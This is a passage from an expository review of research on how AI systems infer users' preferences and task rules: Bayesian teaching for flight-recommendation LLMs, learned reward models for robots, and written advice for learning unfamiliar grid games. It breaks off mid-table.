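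### Learning from an ideal learner's mistakes

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching. The Bayesian Assistant played ten games with each of the 624 users, which produced 6,240 conversations. The researchers kept all its recommendations, right or wrong, along with the users' replies. They then trained each language model to predict the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in a given round from the conversation up to that point. The training data included neither the users' reward functions nor the Bayesian Assistant's calculations. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end chips.

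For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on conversations in which the assistant already knew the user's preferences and was always right. The table gives final-round accuracy for flights and for two tasks not included in the training.

| Task | Model | Untrained (%) | Trained on correct answers (%) | Bayesian teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
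| | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, do better than models trained on the correct answers. Early in a game, the correct answer depends partly on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so it is partly random given the model's input. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends on the flights and the choices so far, which are in that input. After one round, the models trained on its guesses scored 55 to 57 percent on flights, close to the Bayesian Assistant's own 58 percent, while those trained on correct answers scored 43 to 50 percent.

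Two further experiments with Gemma 2 9B support this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced 40 percent of the correct answers with random wrong ones. Final accuracy was only 45 percent, so mistakes do not help in themselves. The second used Bayesian Assistants that started with false expectations about users. Imitating one whose expectations matched Gemma's gave 71 percent accuracy, and imitating one with the opposite expectations gave 66 percent, both higher than the 61 percent from correct answers.

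After Bayesian teaching, all three models scored far above the human score of 47 percent. But the models had trained on thousands of games, while the people had no practice. The training games also covered all 624 users, so the test included new flights but no new reward functions. People who had studied even a few dozen games might have learned that a preference for expensive flights is common among these users.

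Training sometimes improved a model's choices without improving its stated estimates of the user's preferences. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose to 68 percent when it chose flights directly, but choosing by the preferences it stated on the five-point scale would have given only 36 percent, about the same as before training. For Gemma 2 9B, training on both the recommendations and the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences raised the two measures to 78 and 79 percent.

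Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the trained Gemma models. The model trained with Bayesian teaching had matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model trained on correct answers. When the two disagreed, the Bayesian-taught model usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its last.

The researchers then trained simple decoders to extract each model's estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and put those estimates into the Bayesian Assistant's formula. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement only from 84 to 86 percent, so it was already using its estimates about as well as it could. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent, so it had information about the user that it was not fully using.

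To test whether the decoded beliefs affect behaviour, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted internal activity typical of a user with a strong preference, such as one for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77 percent on this test, and the other model scored 52 percent, close to chance. The beliefs decoded from the second model contained real information about the user, but they seem to have had little influence on its recommendations.

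### From flights to hotels, shopping and real people

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities as its features. Success on the hotel task shows that the models learned more than facts about flights, but the reward function has the same form in both tasks. The researchers also varied the number of flight features from two to eight. Bayesian teaching worked better than training on correct answers throughout, and the models' scores relative to the Bayesian Assistant fell only moderately as features were added.

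Web shopping is a more demanding test. It uses descriptions of real products, and each simulated user has goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The possible preferences are hard to list in full, so there is no Bayesian Assistant to imitate. Models trained only on flights with Bayesian teaching reached 69 to 73 percent, compared with 81 to 84 percent for models trained on shopping itself. The advantage of Bayesian teaching over training on correct answers was smaller than for flights, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant. There is no human baseline for hotels or shopping.

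Qiu and colleagues also replaced the simulated users with 500 people, who rated their own preferences and then chose a flight from each of five sets. Untrained models did well with these users from the start but did not improve. The assumptions that lowered their accuracy in the original game helped here, because most people do prefer cheap flights. When the researchers limited the simulated users to reward functions that real participants had stated, the accuracy of untrained Gemma 2 9B rose from 37 to around 60 percent.

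The trained models improved from round to round with real users. Bayesian teaching again beat training on correct answers, but it beat no training in only some model families. The task was difficult partly because people's choices matched their stated preferences only 60 percent of the time, despite instructions to be consistent.

The models with Bayesian teaching also predicted real people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant did. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never choose by mistake, so one mistaken choice can permanently rule out the user's true reward function. In simulations where users chose against their preferences between 10 and 60 percent of the time, the Gemma model with Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned to imitate. The 81 percent is therefore an upper limit only for perfectly consistent users. A better standard for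 real people would allow for mistakes, as the teacher models with an inverse temperature do.

Qiu and colleagues did not have people act as assistants to these 500 users. Human assistants might have done much better with these users than with the simulated ones, because they could have used what they know about travellers.

### Reasoning before answering

The flight experiments did not include models trained to reason at length before they answer. Telling Gemma 2 9B to think step by step raised its final accuracy only from 37 to 39 percent, but Gemma 2 9B is a small model without such training. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer models and measured how much extended reasoning helped.

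Their game has four buttons. Three light up red half the time, and the fourth does so 90 percent of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to name the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so the player has to adapt. The player is identifying a button rather than a reward function, and there is no teacher and no user whose tastes the player must learn. Like the flight task, though, the game requires the player to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence.

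The design measures how well a player collects evidence separately from how well it draws conclusions from that evidence. Inference loss is how much more often the player would have won by naming the button most likely to be the biased one, given the evidence it had collected. Sampling loss is how much more often the best possible player would have won beyond that, by also collecting better evidence. The best strategy is simply to always press the available button that is currently most likely to be the biased one.

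Fifty people took part in a one-hour live competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games. They named the right button about 61 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for optimal play and 25 percent for guessing. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well as people.

Across eight models that played with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. With it, several models matched or surpassed people at inference. Every model still had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. The open model gpt-oss-20b produced roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning for sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision, yet its sampling improved less, so a lack of reasoning about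 sampling does not explain the smaller gain.

These results suggest that reasoning models would beat the 2024 models in the flight game, where the user reveals the preferred flight whatever the assistant recommends, so performance depends only on inference. The evidence is indirect because tracking four buttons is far easier than tracking 624 reward functions, and because the button game never requires a player to apply weights to new options.

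An assistant that can ask questions also needs to choose its evidence well, as in the original flight game, where every request for help lost points. *Value of Information* (2026) extends the version without remarks by letting the model write one multiple-choice question about a single aspect of the user's preferences before it recommends a flight. If the weakness at sampling extends to asking questions, models might ask about price when departure time would settle the choice.

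### Current models in conversation

*Where and What* (2026) treats a customer's remark as an action taken to reach a goal, much as a pragmatic learner does. A language model reduces the remark to an intention, such as comparing two items. The system then estimates whether someone who likes a given item would be more likely to have that intention than someone who dislikes it.

The most relevant results for the strongest models of late 2026 come from *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). *PersonaChatBench* tested 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on helping simulated users with 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Each simulated user has a private card that describes what it needs and how it should behave. For example, one traveller wants a detailed comparison and another wants a clear recommendation.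 The model being tested never sees the card, so it has to learn about the user from the conversation.

Deng and colleagues scored task success separately from how well the model met the user's needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average task score, 80.5 out of 100 over five of the domains, followed by Fable 5.1 with 79.6 and GPT-6 Astra with 77.7. But models that did well at the tasks did not always meet individual users' needs, and the models that best met those needs in one domain were not always the best in another. The two aims can conflict. For example, the original scoring rule for the travel tasks requires the user to make a choice, although helping some users postpone it would serve them better.

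These scores cannot be compared with the 47 percent that people reached in the flight game, because the tasks are different and the benchmark compares models with each other. The benchmark also assesses a need only after the user has expressed it, so a model can do well by responding to what the user says, without inferring unstated preferences.

The users in the flight game also have fixed preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026) criticises earlier conversational benchmarks for assuming that preferences are fixed, and introduces users whose preferences shift during a conversation. The Bayesian Assistant combines all the evidence as if it came from one fixed reward function, so with such a user it would keep relying on choices that no longer reflect what the user wants.

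## Do learned reward models cope with new instructions and new places?

The flight game has at most eight features, and its designers list them in advance. A robot told to "go to the fruit bowl" has to work from the sentence and a camera image, without such a list. A reward model is a neural network that takes an instruction and a situation and outputs a score for how well they match. Researchers train it on instructions paired with examples, such as recordings of someone carrying out the instruction or pictures of the finished result.

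The alternative to a reward model is a policy that maps the instruction and the image straight to an action. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued in *From Language to Goals* that rewards should transfer better. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house. A policy has to both understand the sentence and find the route, which differs from house to house. A robot with a reward model can plan afresh in each new house, if it has the chance. The researchers concede that a policy may be preferable where the robot has no time to practise or practising is dangerous.

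### Rewards from demonstrations

Fu and colleagues tested the idea in simulated houses, with 76 layouts and 14 objects. The commands follow two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y", and the agent has 30 steps to carry each one out. Every training task comes with ten demonstrations of optimal behaviour. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a task, with its command and demonstrations.
2. Use a map of the house to calculate the best policy under the current reward model.
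3. Compare how often this policy and the demonstrations take each action in each place.
4. Raise the reward where the demonstrations go more often, and lower it where the policy does.

In symbols, the adjustment to the network's parameters θ is

change in θ ∝ Σ (ρ_demo − ρ_policy) · ∇r,

where ρ is how often each action occurs in each situation and ∇r is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the reward there. If the command is "go to the cup" and the policy heads for the sink, the update raises the reward for images that contain the cup and lowers it for images of the sink. Training requires the map, but the finished reward model needs only the image and the command.

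The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and held out two test sets. The "task" set has 236 new combinations of objects and locations in the training houses. The "house" set has 173 tasks in new houses. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Training tasks | New combinations | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from optimal behaviour | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
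| Reward from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward trained on the true values | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The reward model kept about half of its success rate in new houses, and the copied policy kept about a fifth. But the policy was already much worse on the training tasks, so poor transfer explains only part of the gap. The comparison with the adversarial method, which trains a network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's own, is more informative because both methods used the same planning procedure and did equally well in training. In new houses, the reward learned from demonstrations was eight points better.

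These scores also depend on complete knowledge of the new house, which the researchers used to calculate the best policy for the learned rewards. The copied policy did not have this knowledge. When the agent had to learn by trial and error instead, its success rate in new houses fell to 8.0 percent, no better than the copied policy's. Most of this failure came from exploration, because an agent that moves at random almost never reaches the goal. Even the model trained on the true reward values succeeded only 9.2 percent of the time.

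The researchers then added a bonus, calculated from the map, for getting closer to the goal. The model trained on true values rose to 57.5 percent, but the one trained on demonstrations reached only 14.9 percent. The second model's rewards were noisy. A planner with a map can ignore small errors because it can locate the large reward at the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal follows the errors. The agent also often received learned rewards for reaching the right place without putting the object down.

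### Rewards from finished results

A demonstration shows a whole route, although many instructions only concern where it ends. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a reward model on goal states alone. Their system, AGILE, works in a five-by-five grid of coloured blocks, with instructions that amount to "put a red circle above a blue square". The reward model and the policy learn together:

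1. The agent receives an instruction and acts on it.
2. The system stores the states that the agent reaches and labels them "not done".
3. The reward model learns to tell these states from an expert's examples of finished results.
4. The agent earns 1 point in any state that the reward model thinks is more likely than not to be a finished result, and uses these points to improve its policy.

Once the agent starts to succeed, this loop also labels its successes "not done", which makes the reward model worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the stored states that looked most like successes. Discarding the top 75 percent worked best, and the agent then carried out 99.5 percent of its instructions. With 8,000 examples the success rate was about 60 percent, and the best results took more than 100,000.

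To test the agent on new instructions, the researchers held out a tenth of the 990 possible instructions. The agent did as well on these as on the others. The test was fairly easy because every word was familiar and some instructions were equivalent to others, such as standing east of a square and having the square to one's west. The network's design probably helped too, since it combined one module per word according to the instruction's grammar.

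In another test, the instructions stayed the same but red squares could no longer move. The agent's success rate on instructions about red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent, although nearly all of those instructions could still be carried out. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train the agent further under the new conditions, which raised the rate to 69.3 percent. The reward model still identified the goal correctly when the policy's learned behaviour no longer worked, which is the advantage Fu and colleagues had predicted. Either the reward model or too little training could explain why the recovery was only partial.

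AGILE is most useful where a reward function would be hard to write by hand. The 36 instructions for arranging blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake" had about 390 million correct results, and the system trained on 100,000 of them. People inspected 200 attempts and judged 58 percent correct. The agent succeeded 92 percent of the time with four blocks but 24 percent with eight, because blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

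### Telling the model what to ignore

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so a reward model can learn the wrong one and fail when the scene changes. If the person sits next to the laptop in every demonstration of "Stay away from the laptop", the model may learn to avoid the person instead. Hwang and colleagues designed Masked IRL, the method they use for their mug-carrying robot arm, to prevent this.

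The robot's situation consists of 19 numbers: the position and rotation of its hand, and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. The five features in the simulated preferences are the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. GPT-4o reads each instruction and marks every one of the 19 numbers as relevant (*m* = 1) or irrelevant (*m* = 0). For the laptop instruction, the relevant ones are the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the system disturbs the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

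penalty = Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) · |*r*(*s* with number *j* disturbed) − *r*(*s*)|,

where *s* is the situation and *r* is the reward under the given instruction. The training objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the usual error on the demonstrations.

The saving in data of up to 4.7 times mentioned earlier is relative to plain language conditioning, the method of Fu and colleagues, in which the network receives the instruction but is trained without the penalty. The researchers also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from GPT-4o, because the model could not use a number that had been marked irrelevant by mistake. The penalty only discourages the model from using such a number, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake.

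These experiments score a learned reward by its win rate, which is how often it prefers the better of two paths. The paths and object positions were new. The preferences were only partly new, because in simulation the researchers trained each model on 40 preferences and then briefly on demonstrations of the 30 test preferences. The simulation therefore measures how quickly a model adapts to a new preference. The researchers omitted the additional training in a test on a real robot arm, which used 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. In that test, the paths Masked IRL chose had 44.8 percent less regret than those chosen by plain conditioning, or 59.4 percent less with perfect marks.

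When an instruction leaves out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"), GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and writes one or more complete versions of the instruction before the relevant numbers are marked. At least one version was correct 76.4 percent of the time. Clarification also raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 percent, compared with 79 percent for clear instructions.

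Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4 percent higher win rate on test preferences than plain conditioning with ambiguous instructions. This figure is probably optimistic, because the experiment covered only six preferences, each about a single feature. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and a robot in someone's home would not know which round was most accurate.

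### What is new in each test

None of these three studies tests whether a model copes with ordinary rewording, because their commands follow templates or a fixed grammar. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReWiND* by writing three alternatives to each instruction, such as "shut the door" for "close the door". Their reward model watches a video and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. Across the wordings, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with actual progress, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.52 when the training data had no paraphrases from a language model.

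| What is new | Example | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Shut the door" for "close the door" | Zhang and colleagues |
| Combination | A familiar cup and a familiar bed, never paired before | Fu and colleagues; Bahdanau and colleagues |
| Layout | An unknown house, or a laptop in a new position | Fu and colleagues; Hwang and colleagues |
| Rules of the world | Red squares that no longer move | Bahdanau and colleagues |
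| Preference | A user who wants the mug near the laptop | Hwang and colleagues |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless we specify the kind of novelty. None of the tests has a human baseline. People gave demonstrations to the robot arm and judged the block arrangements, but nobody had to learn a reward function from the same examples as the model, as the assistants in the flight game did. Most people could presumably carry a cup to a bed in an unfamiliar house, but no one measured this under the same conditions. The 36.4 percent in new houses therefore shows how much transfers, but not how the model compares with people.

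### Reward models for robots in 2026

Trial and error, which failed with the rewards of Fu and colleagues, has since become practical. Zhang and colleagues train their model to reward partial progress and to give no reward when the video doesn't match the instruction. They also play parts of the training videos backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it and the model learns to lower its estimate of progress. On a two-armed robot, an hour of practice with these rewards raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. Three of the tasks were new to the robot because they involved clutter, a new spatial relation or an unfamiliar phrase ("the fruit-colored object"). The improvement was not due to the learned reward alone, because the robot started from a policy that already had some relevant skills and a person told it when it had succeeded.

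In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a person to report success. They trained their reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including recordings of failures. In one task, using the model raised a robot's success rate from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes. With an earlier reward model, from *RoboReward* (2026), the robot reached only 55 percent because the model often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object.

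The newest models still confuse one object with another. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested new places and changed instructions separately. The new places differ in appearance, lighting and clutter. One measure is how often a model scores a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one. Another pairs a video of a success with the true instruction and four false ones, which change the object, action, placement or constraint. The model passes only if it assigns the video more progress under the true instruction than under any of the false ones, which would happen 20 percent of the time by chance.

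| Model | Success recognised, familiar place (%) | Success recognised, new place (%) | True instruction preferred, familiar place (%) | True instruction preferred, new place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 89.9 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 84.1 | 50.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 88.8 | 46.7 | 41.1 |

Moving to a new place lowers these models' scores by at most about seven points on either measure. The models have much more trouble with small changes to the instruction, even in familiar places. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the true instruction 94 percent of the time when the false one named another action, but only 61 percent when it named another object. Flora, which was trained specifically on graded robot attempts, did best. Liu and colleagues compare the models with simple reference scores, such as random or constant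 ones, but again not with people.

Part of the problem may be that general-purpose models tend to score videos as if the robot were doing what the instruction says. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at *unfolding* the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any movement in the picture. To avoid this, they split the job into two model calls. The first describes the video without access to the instruction, and the second defines what success would look like and scores the description against it.

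This method needs no training on robot data. With GPT-6 Astra, it scored highest on three benchmarks, ahead of specially trained reward models. By contrast, *RoboReward* had reported in January that its own small trained model outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

Robot policies still have trouble with new concepts. In *BURGER* (2026), policies that draw what an instruction asks for could apply a familiar spatial relation to a new pair of objects, but could not draw a kind of object missing from their training. *MESA* (2026) likewise found that current robot policies have substantial room for improvement at following language and coping with unfamiliar conditions. A general-purpose model could probably still judge whether a drawing shows the right object, but the robot would have to learn to draw it by practising.

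## How much does written advice speed up learning a new game?

In *Language and Experience*, Colas and colleagues gave people and a model the same written advice about unfamiliar video games. Advice from an earlier human player cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the model needed from 2.5 to 1.25. These advisers had worked out the games by playing them, and some had got things wrong, whereas the experimenters in the robot game and the flight game showed the teachers the reward function.

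### The games and the advice

Each of the ten games is played on a grid of coloured squares. The player moves a dark blue square with the arrow keys and in some games can also shoot with the space bar. The player isn't told what the other colours do, how to score points or how to win. In beesAndBirds, the player wins by touching all the green squares. Yellow and orange squares kill the player on contact, but a light green square can destroy them once the player lets it out from behind the purple squares. In jaws, the player wins by staying alive. In relational, the player has to push squares together to make the kinds that can destroy the blue ones.

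The 120 participants formed three groups of 40, one for each condition, and about 20 people from each group played any one game. The first group had no advice and wrote a message for a future player after each game. The second group read these messages, and the third read messages that the model had written after playing. Each message went to one reader, who could look at it again during play and knew that it might contain mistakes. Writers earned the same bonus as their readers, up to 20 cents a game, so they had a reason to be helpful. The model played each game 20 times per condition and read the same messages as people did.

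People had 15 lives per game, as stated in their instructions. Colas and colleagues also mention 10 lives in the caption of an overview diagram and in the results, which cover only the first 10 lives.

### A rule set as a short program

The researchers wrote the games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), in which a few dozen lines define a playable game. Each of the model's hypotheses about the rules is also a complete VGDL program, so the model can run it to simulate what would happen if the hypothesis were right.

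| Part of the rule set | Example from beesAndBirds | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | Yellow squares move about | How the game works |
| Collision | Light green destroys orange | How the game works |
| Points | +1 for each green square touched | Reward |
| Winning | No green squares remain | Reward |
| Losing | The player dies | Reward |

The model combines its own experience *E* with the advice *L* to judge each rule set *T*:

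P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) · P(*L* | *T*) · P(*T*).

P(*T*), the probability of rule set *T* before play, is higher for simpler rule sets. To calculate P(*E* | *T*), the model replays its own moves 20 times under *T* and counts how often the observed events occur. To calculate P(*L* | *T*), it prompts Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model, with a description of *T* and a request for advice to a future player, then reads off the probability Llama assigns to the exact message the learner received. This corresponds to the teacher's equation in the Rational Speech Acts framework, with a language model in place of a handwritten utility function.

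Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets, so the model keeps only 20 candidates at a time. It repeatedly changes one rule in a candidate, always keeping the change if it makes the candidate more probable and sometimes keeping it if not. The advice also influences which changes the model tries. Llama answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when dark blue touches yellow, and the model gives these answers and its ordinary way of proposing rules equal weight.

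### One update for "avoid yellow"

Suppose two rule sets differ in only one line. In one, touching yellow kills the player, and in the other, it does nothing. The model initially gives any two kinds of object a 25 percent chance of affecting each other and divides this evenly among nine possible effects. Death by yellow therefore starts with a probability of 0.25 / 9, or about 0.028, compared with 0.75 for no effect, which makes no effect 27 times as likely.

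Before moving, the player receives the message "avoid yellow". Suppose, for illustration, that the language model gives these words a probability of 0.02 if the writer believes that yellow kills and 0.0001 if the writer believes that yellow is harmless. The message is 200 times as likely under the first rule set, so the odds in its favour become 200 to 27, a probability of 0.88. If the player later touches a yellow square and survives, the model will discard the first rule set, because contact with yellow ends in death in all 20 simulations of that rule set.

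To act, the model takes the most probable rule set and lists the collisions it could bring about. Each gets a value for usefulness, from 0 to 10 for one that helps to win, plus a value for curiosity:

curiosity = 1 − share of the 20 candidates that agree on the most common outcome.

If half of the 20 candidates predict that touching yellow is fatal and half predict no effect, touching yellow has a curiosity value of 0.5. If all 20 agree, the value is 0. The model picks a goal at random, favouring those with higher values, and searches for a sequence of ten actions that achieves it. The search adds 100 points for winning and subtracts 100 for losing. Once the model believes the warning, touching yellow has little curiosity value and risks the 100-point penalty.

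### How much advice helped

Colas and colleagues also measured the gain as a difference in normalised area under the learning curve, which is higher when learners complete levels in fewer lives. The table compares each kind of learner with the same kind playing without advice.

| Learner | Gain from a person's advice | Gain from the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.04 | 0.088 |

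All four gains are statistically significant, though the model's gain from human advice is only moderately so (p = 0.033). The model probably gained less than people because it had less room to improve. People with human advice needed about as many attempts as the model did without advice. People's slightly larger gain from model-written advice could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The advice changed what players tried. In four games, people and models who had read about a danger died 37 to 67 percent less often on average. In the game relational, those who had read that some squares can be turned into tools found the essential combinations 43 to 83 percent faster.

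Advice helped people least in games that depend on quick reactions, such as aliens and missileCommand. Colas and colleagues are inconsistent about portals, which they first list among the games where advice helped most, because a message can describe its many hazards, and later among those where people hardly improved. Human advice helped the model little in relational, where people described the complicated rules imprecisely, and in plaqueAttack, where they often left out important mechanics. Advice helped both people and models in avoidGeorge, where the strategy is hard to guess, and in beesAndBirds, jaws and pushBoulders, where the main dangers are easy to describe.

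Longer messages and more detailed descriptions of how to win helped both people and the model. Messages that helped people also tended to help the model, but the correlations were only between 0.16 and 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains, so this is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that people and the model combine words and experience in similar ways.

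Without the multiple-choice step, the model could still use the message to judge rule sets but not to propose them. Its score fell by 0.058, leaving 0.030 of the 0.088 gain from model-written advice. About two thirds of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the message to find good candidates, which makes sense for a learner that can consider only 20 rule sets at once.

### The agents that failed

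A reinforcement learning agent built on a neural network completed no level within ten lives. Given 2,000 episodes per game, it solved aliens, where every hit earns a point, within its first 50 lives. It still completed no level of relational, preconditions or avoidGeorge, where rewards are rare. The agent received no advice because earlier methods for teaching such agents to use language need thousands of episodes of practice.

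Hints can speed up this kind of training. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), agents that received regular suggestions from a language model reached a 50 percent success rate on a simple navigation task after 120,000 frames, nine times faster than agents without suggestions, which needed 1.08 million. Even 120,000 frames is far more practice than ten short lives of a game.

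Colas and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B play the games directly, with a scratchpad of up to 400 words for notes. Without advice, it completed no levels in seven of the ten games and at most one level in each of the others. Advice did not significantly improve its performance. This result is weak evidence about current models. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reasoning models on games of the same family, and the best completed 65 percent of levels without advice from an earlier player.

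Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how well current models use advice in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, where an agent earns up to five marks per life. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 marks on its own and 4.99 with a correct note of at most 300 characters from the world's designer. The other five models averaged at least 4.61 with the note.

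This gap is partly due to how Liu chose the worlds. Liu kept a world only if one of the six models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached the goal in at least eight of ten lives with the note and at most two of ten without it. Liu also had to reword several notes before that model could use them, even though they already contained every rule. Still, the results show that current language models can act on good advice without a separate program to infer the rules.

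### Why model-written advice suited the model

The model learned more from model-written messages than from human ones, by 0.052 on the same scale. This could have been because the model played better, and so understood more that it could pass on. To test this, Colas and colleagues had the model write advice from the recorded games of human players. The model still learned more from this advice than from what the players had written. The reported advantage, 0.21, is suspiciously large next to 0.052 and may be a misprint, but its direction supports their conclusion that the difference comes from how people write.

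People gave general tips ("take time to look for safe patterns"), drew comparisons ("orange is like terminator") and described their feelings. A tip to look for safe patterns is about equally likely under any rules, so it barely changes the model's beliefs. To learn from the comparison, the model would need a language model that connects a film villain with a square that chases the player. Human readers can use such remarks, but they too did at least as well with the plainer messages written by the model.

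The model also had an advantage in interpreting messages written by copies of itself. It writes advice by prompting Llama with a description of its best rule set and instructions to cover the controls, winning, losing, points and less obvious mechanics in clear sentences. It interprets advice by giving Llama the same instructions and calculating how likely the message is. This calculation exactly describes how another copy of the model produces a message, but only approximates how a person does. The comparison would be fairer if one language model wrote the advice and a different one interpreted it. Colas and colleagues propose trying other language models in both roles, but this study used only Llama.

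### What wrong advice does

About 11 percent of the human messages contained errors. One player of avoidGeorge advised readers to shoot green squares to turn them purple. Shots turn purple squares green, and the player loses when no green squares remain. Another player thought people won jaws by moving over the purple and red squares, but the aim is to survive.

In avoidGeorge, one message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous. The person and the model that received it never touched green squares in their first three lives, while other players touched them about five times on average in the same period. Colas and colleagues do not report how much the warning reduced the number of levels either player completed. This is only one message, but it shows why a false warning can last, because a player who obeys it never collects the evidence that would refute it. False advice about how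 to win is easier to discover, because the player follows it and the level does not end.

The model is particularly vulnerable to such errors because it treats the adviser's beliefs as the true rules, a simplification that Colas and colleagues describe in their conference slides. In a complete account of advice, the true rules shape the adviser's experience, the experience shapes the adviser's beliefs, and the beliefs shape the message. The model leaves out the first two steps because reversing all three is difficult. It can therefore infer that a message expresses a correct belief in an unusual way, but not that the adviser was mistaken. It also can't treat "I think" as a sign of doubt, because it represents the adviser as certain of one set of rules.

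People could allow for mistakes, as the instructions encouraged them to, but the person who received the false warning obeyed it. That can be sensible when testing the warning might lose a life. A better model would account for the chance that the adviser was wrong and would occasionally risk a life to check, especially early in a game, when it has many left.

### Passing advice down a chain

Most advisers in this experiment had plenty of lives to understand a game before they wrote about it. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had tested what happens when each adviser has played only a little. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten VGDL games, then wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The first players won almost 20 levels over the ten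 games, and each generation won about 1.5 levels more than the one before.

The researchers compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives in an earlier experiment. In most games, a typical chain reached the same level as a typical lone player after about the same number of lives. Very little knowledge seems to have been lost when players passed on what they had learned in writing. The chains may have been at a disadvantage, since each new player restarted from the first level while lone players continued from the level where they had died. However, the two groups came from different recruitment services, and people with unlimited lives may have taken more risks.

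Each player in a chain started from the previous player's message and could add to it, change it or delete it. The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, and additions made up about 80 percent of the editing. Players who did well edited more than those who did badly. This helped chains recover from a weak player, who often left a good message largely intact for the next person.

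Colas and colleagues ran similar chains with ten generations of their model. Performance rose in the eight games that the model had not mastered in the first generation, but it sometimes fell again in relational and plaqueAttack. In relational, one wrong push can make a level impossible, so even a player who knows the rules can fail in both lives. In plaqueAttack, two strategies work, and a message that described one could lead later players away from the other.

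*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an ideal chain of learners, in which each learner passes on a complete set of beliefs, including how uncertain they are, and the next learner starts from them. In theory, this chain learns as much as a single learner who has seen all the evidence. Real messages leave out some of that information, and in the paper's simulations, a difference of a fraction of a bit (one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question) could decide whether knowledge kept growing or leveled off.

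Liu measured this loss in current language models. In each world, eight agents played one life each, and each passed only a 300-character note to the next. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything. The table gives average marks out of five, counting only lives 5 to 8 for the chain and the single agent.

| Model | No note | Chain of notes | One agent, full memory | Designer's note |
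|---|---|---|---|---|
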